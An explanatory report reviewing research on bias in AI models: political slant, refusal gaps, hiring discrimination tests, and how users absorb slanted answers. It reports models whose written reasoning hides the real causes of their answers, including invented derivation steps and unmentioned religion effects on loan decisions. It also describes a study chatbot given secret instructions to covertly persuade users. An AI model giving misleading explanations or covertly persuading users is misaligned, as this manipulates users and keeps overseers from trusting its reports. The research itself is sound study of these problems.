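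The pattern could be passive or deliberate, and the Oversight Board does not claim to know which. In places where mocking a king is a crime, people publish less mockery, so a model has fewer examples to learn from. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), points to this kind of inequality in who can produce and suppress information. A developer might also have deliberately trained its model to avoid content that could get someone arrested. Speech laws cannot explain the whole pattern, because the models refused requests about Taiwan more often than requests about one of the restrictive countries.

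The researchers sent all their requests in English from Australia, so the law in the user's location does not by itself explain the refusals. They also used the models through developers' interfaces, with the optional content filters switched off. People using a finished chatbot might see more or fewer refusals.

### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this text often leaves out important causes of the answer, so a user cannot rely on it to detect a bias from a single reply.

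Much of this evidence comes from planting a hint in a question. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. Its derivation ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the hint and invented steps to reach that answer. In another experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a planted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

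Planted hints are artificial, however, and passive bias depends on details that users include for other reasons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched for such details automatically. One AI system read a sample of applications and proposed factors that might affect a decision. Another wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and the tested model decided on both. If the factor changed decisions significantly, a further system checked whether the model had cited it. A factor counted as unmentioned if the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the two decisions differed.

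Researchers tested seven models on decisions about loans, university places and jobs. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion, a difference of about 90 approvals across 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed between the two versions. In one pair, it described the applicant's debt as insurmountable when rejecting one version, and as outweighed by good credit when approving the other. Either explanation would look sensible to a user who saw only one.

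Most of the unmentioned effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points, which a single user has almost no chance of noticing. Some had nothing to do with race, sex or religion. For instance, two Gemma models approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally.

Models differed greatly in how openly they discussed such factors. GPT-4.1 cited one factor related to race in 6% of its responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5%. A model can still be swayed by a factor it cites. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, cited the factors it was tested on about as often as a related model without that training, so training a model to reason may not make it more open.

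Models also sometimes give an unbiased answer after biased reasoning. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was mostly below 0.6. *BiasTrace* (2026) still describes the relationship as poorly understood. Users also cannot rely on a model's reasoning to remove a bias. Apsel and Jones saw large reductions in some models, but *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning reduced gender bias only superficially, and that the improvement did not carry over to new settings.

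### Which results survive the objections

Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, so an apparent bias may come from the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied this with moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models tended to answer "no" even when a rephrased question made "yes" the equivalent reply. Such a model would answer "no" both to introducing the turbine pause and to repealing it, regardless of which policy was already in place.

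The models' general preference for "no" probably does not explain the whole status quo result. The University of Waterloo reports that the models answered "yes" to 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones, and a preference for "no" would lower both figures. Cheung and colleagues also found that models favoured inaction more than people did. The Oversight Board used only one wording for each request, so its refusal rates might change with another. But it used the same wording for every country, so wording is less likely to explain the gap between countries.

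Many of these studies also use AI systems to judge the answers, and those judges can be biased too. When Zhang and colleagues asked their four models to label news articles as left, right or centre, all four tended to rate election coverage as more right-wing than it was, while three tended to rate coverage of race and racism as more left-wing than it was. Because a judge's bias can depend on the topic, a single fixed adjustment would not correct it.

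This objection is most serious for the editing experiment. The scoring programs might react differently to polished AI prose than to the casual posts it replaced, and no human raters checked the size of the shifts. Tsirtsis and colleagues did test whether the scores tracked opinions at all. When they told the models to take increasingly conservative viewpoints, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. The direction of the bias is therefore more credible than its exact size.

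Judges in the other studies had simpler tasks. Recognising a refusal, or advice to go ahead with a plan, is easier than measuring how strongly a post supports feminism. Pairs of human reviewers checked 390 responses for the Oversight Board and found its automated labels right 97% of the time. The system that Arcuschin and colleagues used to check for unmentioned factors matched human judgement only 84% of the time. It mostly erred by counting a factor as cited when people judged that it was not, so it would miss unmentioned biases more often than it would report false ones.

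Companies replace their models so quickly that any of these figures may be out of date. The status quo result is the least likely to be, because two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. It is also large and appeared in all the models tested, which makes it the strongest finding here. The refusal gap was well measured in March 2026, but only some models had it, so a new release could widen or remove it.

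Better measurement cannot settle which baseline to use. *IssueBench* points out that on some issues people would want a model to take a consistent side. Caution about change can also be sensible, since repealing a policy has downsides that never adopting it does not, and Wynes thinks a preference for the status quo may be good in medical advice. Likewise, refusing to write a flyer against the Thai king could keep someone out of prison, though refusing to write a limerick for a user in Australia is harder to defend. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect of a factor, fair or unfair. A lender might argue that a formally written application is a sign of care, but would struggle to justify basing a loan decision on the applicant's religion.

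## Whether people rely on AI answers and take on their slant

A slanted AI answer can change someone's opinion only if they read and believe it. Surveys show fairly well how many people read AI answers. Researchers need experiments to find out whether readers take on the slant, and in most of these experiments they added the slant themselves.

### How many people get facts and news from AI

Few people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute (2026), a centre for journalism research at the University of Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people said they used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source of news. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, notes that weekly use is not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States. In August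 2025, 75% of American adults said they never got news from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*.

Far more people read AI text in search results, without opening a chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*, a survey from February 2026, 60% of American adults and 72% of those under 30 said they at least occasionally read the AI summaries at the top of search results. According to the Reuters Institute, Google restricts these summaries in searches about breaking news but shows them for background questions. The answer to a background question, such as why a strike began, leaves more room for a slant than a headline does.

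Half of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reports a similar share from another survey, 45.2% in May 2026, but also an estimate that AI accounted for only 6.3% of working hours. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing. In both tasks, users can leave the choice of facts or words to a model.

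Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. In all, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would have one on these topics about every twelve days.

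The people who ask chatbots about politics may be the hardest to sway. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Use was also above average among people who placed themselves on the far left (16%) or the far right (15%). Velez and colleagues note that politically engaged people tend to have the most settled opinions.

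### How often people check

Someone who uses AI for news relies on it only when they believe or act on an answer without checking it against another source. Trust is some indication of reliance. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. But people who distrust chatbots tend to avoid them, so the gap does not prove that using a chatbot makes people more trusting.

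Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all. Among those users, the share is 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. More than half therefore do not regularly open a source, and the true share may be higher because people tend to overstate habits that sound responsible.

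Opening a single source would also seldom reveal a slant, and some people check with the chatbot itself. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is. This use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press has little freedom. Waight and colleagues found that models tend to favour the governments of such countries when answering in those countries' languages, so a model's judgement of a newspaper there could also favour the state.

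*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, saw a biased AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3% of those in which it agreed. Participants in the hiring experiments that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite deferred to AI much more often.

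### Opinions and purchases after reading an AI summary

Of the main experiments on political opinions, only Shu and colleagues' tested a slant that nobody had added on purpose. They had 1,912 people, chosen to resemble the American population, read about the Seattle strike and a series of student protests in 1968 that led to the first departments of ethnic studies. They randomly assigned each person to read Wikipedia's summaries, GPT-4o's default summaries, or summaries that GPT-4o had written with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

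Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47, and readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57. This difference is small, at 0.14 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). If you picked one reader from each group at random, the reader of the AI summaries would have the more liberal score about 54% of the time. The summaries that researchers had deliberately made liberal had about twice the effect (0.21 points, or 0.28 standard deviations) of the default summaries, whose slant nobody had requested.

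This result is less certain than it looks. When Shu and colleagues examined liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. The groups may have been too small. About 480 people read each version, barely enough to detect an effect of 0.14. If those readers had divided equally into three groups, an effect of that size would have been significant in a given group only about a quarter of the time, and the study would have missed it in all three more than 40% of the time.

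But Shu and colleagues also ran a test to distinguish a true absence of effect from a lack of data, and it found moderate evidence of no effect within the groups. An overall effect requires an effect on at least some readers, so the two results are hard to reconcile, and only a larger experiment could settle the question. The evidence for an effect from the deliberately liberal summaries is stronger, because that effect appeared in all three groups.

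Summaries can also change what people buy. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested five families of models and found that their summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42% of cases, for instance from positive to neutral. People were also 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. If half of the review's readers would buy the product, then 66% of the summary's readers would buy it if the 32% is a relative increase, or 82% if it is an increase in percentage points.

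Nobody planted a slant in these summaries either, but it is unclear whether a consistent slant caused the extra purchases. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports that when GPT-3.5 summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, it made 8.1% of them less favourable and 7.9% more favourable, so the changes almost cancelled out. The most common change, in all four models, was from positive to neutral, which one would expect to reduce sales. The shoppers in the later experiment may have happened to read summaries that had become more favourable, or a short, tidy summary may make a product more appealing regardless of its tone.

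### Writing with a biased assistant

An AI's slant can also affect the many people who use it to write. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some of them with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had instructed the assistant to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal began with "In my view", and the assistant suggested adding that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

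Afterwards, participants with the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those without it. Even people who had accepted none of its suggestions moved towards its position, so reading the suggestions had some effect by itself. But the suggestions had less influence when Williams-Ceci and colleagues presented them as fixed text. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from people putting the assistant's views into their own writing. Tsirtsis and colleagues found slants in AI editing that nobody had planted, and this experiment suggests that such edits could change the writer's opinion as well as the reader's.

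Most participants did not realise that the assistant was biased. About three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. People discount a bias they know about. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT argue for economists' consensus view with people who held a common misconception. The chatbot persuaded fewer people if they thought it was politically biased. Users rarely have a reason to suspect passive bias, so they will often fail to discount it.

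A general warning may not be enough to make people suspicious. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced its influence. Labels on finished text have had similarly little effect. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as coming from AI or from a human expert.

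Warnings did work in the three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which used a simulated medical task. Participants judged whether a tissue sample came from a sick patient by whether it had more dark or light cells, first with help from an AI system that consistently made one kind of error, then without it. Warning them that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to take on its errors. The warnings may have worked here because participants who doubted the AI could look at the cells again, whereas someone writing about the death penalty has no such way to check. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) also found that people who already knew more about AI were less affected by biased models, though the correlation was weak.

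### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In everyday life, people choose what to ask a chatbot, and they rarely ask about any one political subject. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform to measure persuasion under these conditions. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to the platform. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks.

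For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone). It could argue at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

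The covert chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of its users had not seen any mention of it. Velez and colleagues then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the platform for all three groups. Even then, 40% of the covert group never encountered basic income.

The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The uncertainty range for the 1-point figure is −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on the vote could be zero.

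The scarcity of openings explains only part of the gap. Membership of the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate for the people whom the arguments reached:

*Effect on people reached:* 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Reaching everyone would thus have only doubled the effect, to about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also much shorter. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation that included them, compared with 212 words in the open one. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

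Some users did sense the covert arguments. People who used the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely than the ordinary chatbot's users to say that it felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both secretly and effectively. A passive slant might be less noticeable, because it can affect the answer to a user's own question without the chatbot having to change the subject.

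### Why the results differ

Three of the experiments measured opinions on five-point scales, so their results are roughly comparable, although they asked about different issues.

| Experiment | Slant | What people did | When researchers measured opinions | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Unplanted | Read default AI summaries of two events | Straight after each summary | 0.10 |
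| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Planted | Wrote with biased suggestions | Straight after writing | Almost 0.5 |
| Velez and colleagues, covert arguments | Planted | Used a chatbot as they liked | After eight weeks | 0.05 |
| Velez and colleagues, open persuasion | Planted | Had one conversation on the subject | Straight after the conversation | 0.49 |

Researchers who plant a slant can make it as strong as they like. The writing assistant argued for one side of a yes-or-no question, while GPT-4o's default summaries only emphasized some facts more than others. The gap between half a point and a tenth of a point probably comes partly from this difference in strength, and partly from the fact that people wrote with the assistant but only read the summaries. No experiment here varied both the strength of the slant and the task, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

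Shu and colleagues asked for opinions as soon as people had finished reading, so a change that lasted only minutes would look the same as a permanent one. Velez and colleagues planned to question people again four weeks after the experiment, but cancelled the survey because the covert effect was so small. They therefore do not know how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

A smaller experiment they ran during the four introductory weeks suggests that some effects last. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account. The favourable account moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is closer to passive bias than an argument about basic income is, because the two chatbots differed in how they presented a subject people were already discussing. But the researchers still chose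 the subject and deliberately introduced the slant.

In the main experiment, by contrast, the effect was about three times the average among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey. It was much smaller among those who had one within a week. Perhaps the effect of the covert arguments faded quickly because they were so brief. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because people's own behaviour determined who had a recent opening.

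The number of topics may matter most, because a passive slant can affect more than one policy. Politics, broadly defined, came up in 5.75% of the conversations with Claude, so a general political slant would have more opportunities to influence people than the covert chatbot had, at 3.4%. The covert chatbot also argued in opposite directions with supporters and opponents, while a passive slant would often push both the same way. So the 1-point result is not an upper limit on the effect of passive bias.

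The 21-point result is not a good guide either. A user who asks about a strike receives several hundred words about it, as in an open conversation, but the model does not know the user's opinion and is not trying to refute it. We might therefore expect an effect between those of the covert arguments and the open conversation. Shu and colleagues' effect of 0.14 standard deviations falls between 0.034 and 0.36, but it comes from one experiment on two events, and that experiment measured opinions only right after reading.

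### What a decisive study would need

A decisive study would test a slant that nobody planted, as Shu and colleagues did, over months of ordinary use, as Velez and colleagues did. Researchers would randomly assign people to use either a model as its developer released it or the same model after further training to remove a slant that audits had measured on many subjects. The two versions would have to be equally helpful and pleasant to use, or people might use one more than the other. Participants would ask whatever they liked and, some time after the experiment, answer questions about a wide range of issues.

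Removing the slant requires choosing a neutral baseline, and critics could object to any choice. Adding a third assistant that leaned slightly the other way would reduce this problem. If people absorb a model's slant, the three groups' views should fall in the same left-to-right order as their assistants, no matter which assistant counts as neutral.

The study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of the covert arguments, it would need:

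*People per group:* n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.034² ≈ 13,600

Asking people for their opinions beforehand would greatly reduce this number. Such questions and the other information Velez and colleagues collected in advance made their estimates precise enough that about 2,800 people per group would have been enough. But those figures are for a single issue on which the chatbot had been told to argue. If a passive slant affected only some of the subjects people asked about, the average effect could be even smaller.

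With participants' consent, researchers should also record which subjects each person asked about and whether they opened any sources. If an effect appeared only among people who never opened a source, that would suggest that lack of checking matters. It would not prove it, because people who check may differ in other ways. To test this directly, researchers could randomly vary how prominently the assistants display their sources.

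## Whether bias changes decisions about people

An AI system's slant can affect people who never see its output. This is most visible in hiring, where AI helps choose who gets a job interview. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys that found more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring.

### Tests that change only a name

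Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of invented applications that differ in only one detail, usually the name. Because the qualifications match, a consistent difference in the replies must come from the name. In an experiment in Boston and Chicago, Bertrand and Mullainathan received callbacks for about 9.7% of applications with typically White names and 6.5% of those with typically Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap in callbacks of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer and occupation.

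In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models the same test. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in all. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

Only the pairs in which a model treated the two applicants differently affect the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443:

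*Racial gap:* (953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and none favoured men. Gao and colleagues think post-training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. That is plausible, but their evidence for the old bias comes from a single model.

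A small average gap can also hide a lot of arbitrary treatment. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3 points overall, but swapping the name changed its decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. This implies that the decision favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the White name in about 1,460. Some of the reversals may be noise, because models can give different answers to identical requests. In the rest, a Black or White applicant lost an interview because of their name.

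### Why the tests disagree

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, describes a similar result from Prasanna Tambe and colleagues, who tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral on CVs and interview transcripts in which only names and pronouns changed. The models rated women and minority applicants slightly higher than White men. The differences were often just a few percentage points, but they persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts, left out the transcripts or changed the school district from a diverse one to a mostly White one.

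A 2024 experiment found the opposite for both race and gender. According to the University of Washington, three models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. They never favoured a Black man's name over a White man's. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) stresses this last result, which separate tests of race and gender could miss.

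The type of model may explain much of the conflict. Wilson and Caliskan used embedding models, which turn each CV and job description into a list of numbers and rank the CVs by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. These models don't produce a written answer about whom to interview, so the training that chatbots receive to avoid open prejudice may do little to correct them. Applicants may not know which type of model an employer uses.

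The prompt also affects the size of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and gave them CVs with little other information. The racial gap was close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for one Mistral model rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants, although the instructions against bias had not changed. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points after previously showing almost none.

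Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (They used an older Claude for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) An employer could therefore test a model with a simple prompt, conclude that it was fair, and then introduce a bias by describing the job more fully.

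Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gap, but the gap persisted when they deleted that language. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), however, found that inclusive language in an advertisement gave non-White candidates an advantage over White ones, while coded language about cultural fit put non-White candidates at a disadvantage. The models' input explicitly labeled each candidate's race, which may have made the models more sensitive to the wording around the label.

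### Clues that remain without a name

Even with names removed, applications can still reveal race or background, for example through dialect. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. The models they tested are now old. Elle's more recent *The Dialect Tax* found only small differences between dialects, in no consistent direction, but it tested how reward models score answers, not which jobs a chatbot suggests.

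Newer hiring studies examine clues that remain in an anonymous CV, such as the subtle social and cultural markers in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026). Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from a mostly White one of similar standing (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured graduates of the Black colleges. Race probably explains at least part of the gap, because the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, though a college can also signal prestige or region.

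A model can also introduce differences between people that were not in its input. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, a 2025 article in *Nature* by Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, examined about 1.4 million online images and videos. Women appeared younger than men across occupations, although American census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. When ChatGPT wrote CVs, it described women as younger and less experienced, and when it rated CVs, it gave older men higher scores. A woman who lets a chatbot fill gaps in her CV could therefore end up with a weaker application. A paired test would miss this because it starts with identical CVs.

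### Salaries, loans and medical care

The same model can favour women in one decision and men in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, with the same education, skills and work history but different signs of gender and ethnicity. Five models estimated what the applicant would earn, each in two roles, as a recruiter and as a senior personnel expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men.

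Gender explains only part of the gap between the male and female versions. The male versions also used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. In a smaller experiment that separated wording from gender, the male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations tested. A male name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

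This does not contradict Gao and colleagues. A model could be more willing to interview a woman and still expect her to earn less, partly because women do earn less on average. The estimate becomes harmful when someone uses it to decide what salary to offer or ask for. Keita and colleagues cite a comparison of three tasks in which bias was strongest in salary negotiation advice and negligible in answers to standard test questions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models gave less favourable advice about people whose names suggested they were women or from racial minorities, and the least favourable advice about Black women.

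The evidence on loans and medicine is weaker. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also reports a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who registered their plans in advance and compared applications that differed only by name in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need care first). None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, about two of 36 would look significant by chance even if names had no effect. Asking the models to rank people instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

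Even if applicants' names don't affect a model's lending decisions, other information about who they are might. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved more loans for applicants from minority religions.

### From single decisions to selection rates

Employers and courts rarely have perfectly matched applicants to compare. They can instead compare the share of each group that a tool selects. Suppose it selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 35 of 100 from another:

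*Selection ratio:* (35 / 100) / (50 / 100) = 0.70

American regulators use a guideline, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool would need a closer look. But with only 100 applicants in each group, the 95% uncertainty range runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the true ratio could be well above 0.80. Tambe and colleagues also found some disparities with this measure, but their results were too imprecise for firm conclusions.

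For a given gap, the ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of 3 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.94 if the rates are 50% and 47%. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, a gap of about the same size gave a ratio of 0.67 because employers called few applicants back. We therefore cannot tell from the gap in percentage points alone whether a model treats applicants more equally than an employer does.

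Selection rates and paired tests can legitimately give different results. A low ratio may reflect a real difference in qualifications, which a paired test holds constant. But a tool can pass a paired test and still disadvantage a group. For example, a tool that rejects everyone with an employment gap would treat two identical CVs alike, but it would disadvantage people who have been seriously ill, because they are more likely to have such a gap. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the gap predicts how well someone would do the job.

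### How much a human reviewer corrects

Employers often describe AI as advising a recruiter who makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how far having a person make that decision protects applicants. In the study, 528 people in the United States had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so participants who rejected that candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

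Participants first chose without AI, then with recommendations that favoured neither group or one of them. The moderate bias came from real embedding models, and the extreme bias recommended one group only. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| AI advice | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
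| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extremely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extremely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Human review made no detectable difference to a moderate bias. Against the extreme bias towards White candidates, participants corrected about a fifth of the distortion:

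*Share corrected:* (100 − 90.4) / (100 − 49.3) ≈ 0.19

The share was about the same when the extreme bias went the other way. For low-paid jobs, participants corrected between a quarter and a third. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards some of them.

The experiment may exaggerate how far recruiters would follow a biased tool. When candidates are equally good, following the advice doesn't mean choosing a worse one, but a recruiter might object if the software passed over someone clearly better. The participants were also online volunteers, many with little or no experience of hiring. On the other hand, they saw every CV, whereas a recruiter who reads only the applications at the top of a ranking can't pick out a good candidate the tool has wrongly placed lower down.

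### Whether people would decide more fairly

Human decisions are biased too. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 experiments in 30 countries that found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring, with little change over time. Replacing a prejudiced recruiter with a slightly biased model could therefore make hiring fairer. Gao and colleagues' results give this argument some support, because only one of their 13 newer models had a significant racial gap larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters measured in employers.

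But that comparison is between real employers and models that judged invented applicants using one simple prompt, and Karvonen and Marks showed that a simple prompt can give misleading results. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters with AI directly, on a real recruitment platform where recruiters could search for candidates themselves, let AI match candidates to jobs, or combine the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and the lists became fairer when people deliberated more. Wilson and colleagues' participants also treated the groups about equally until they saw biased advice, though people in an experiment may be more careful than recruiters at work.

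One platform and one experiment are too little evidence to say how human and AI hiring compare in general, but they give reason to doubt that removing people from the process makes it fairer. A better study would have recruiters and a model judge the same real applicants, then track how well the people each selected did the job.

### One model and many employers

An applicant whom one prejudiced recruiter turns down can apply elsewhere. This helps much less if the next employer uses the same model. In the earlier example, ten employers who each wrongly rejected a good applicant one time in five would all reject her about once in 10 million cases if they decided separately. If some or all of them share a model with the same error rate, the chance is much higher:

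*Seven employers share a model, three decide separately:* 0.2 × 0.2³ = 1 in 625

*All ten share a model:* 0.2 = 1 in 5

If seven employers use the same model to screen applicants, someone it wrongly rejects is turned down by all seven. Each employer's error rate stays the same however many share the model, so an audit of any single employer would not reveal the problem. Human recruiters do less damage of this kind as long as their prejudices differ, because a recruiter who dislikes gaps in a CV and another who dislikes a particular college reject different people.

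The calculation assumes that a shared model makes the same decision about an applicant everywhere. In practice, employers advertise different jobs and adjust their software, and the wording of an advertisement can reverse a bias. The true risk is therefore between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 5, depending on how often the same model makes the same decision about the same person.

Some disadvantages probably do recur from one employer to the next. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models prefer CVs they wrote themselves over others of equal quality. In its simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. If 10 in 100 applicants who wrote their own CVs were shortlisted, about 12 to 16 in 100 of those who used the model would be. Someone who writes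 without AI would face this disadvantage at every employer that uses such a model, and would have no obvious way to discover it.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit may decide how far a software company is responsible for job rejections by the many employers that use its tools. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the personnel software company Workday in February 2023. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections allegedly came within hours. The plaintiffs claim that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past discrimination without anyone intending it. Workday disputes this and says its tools consider only job qualifications.

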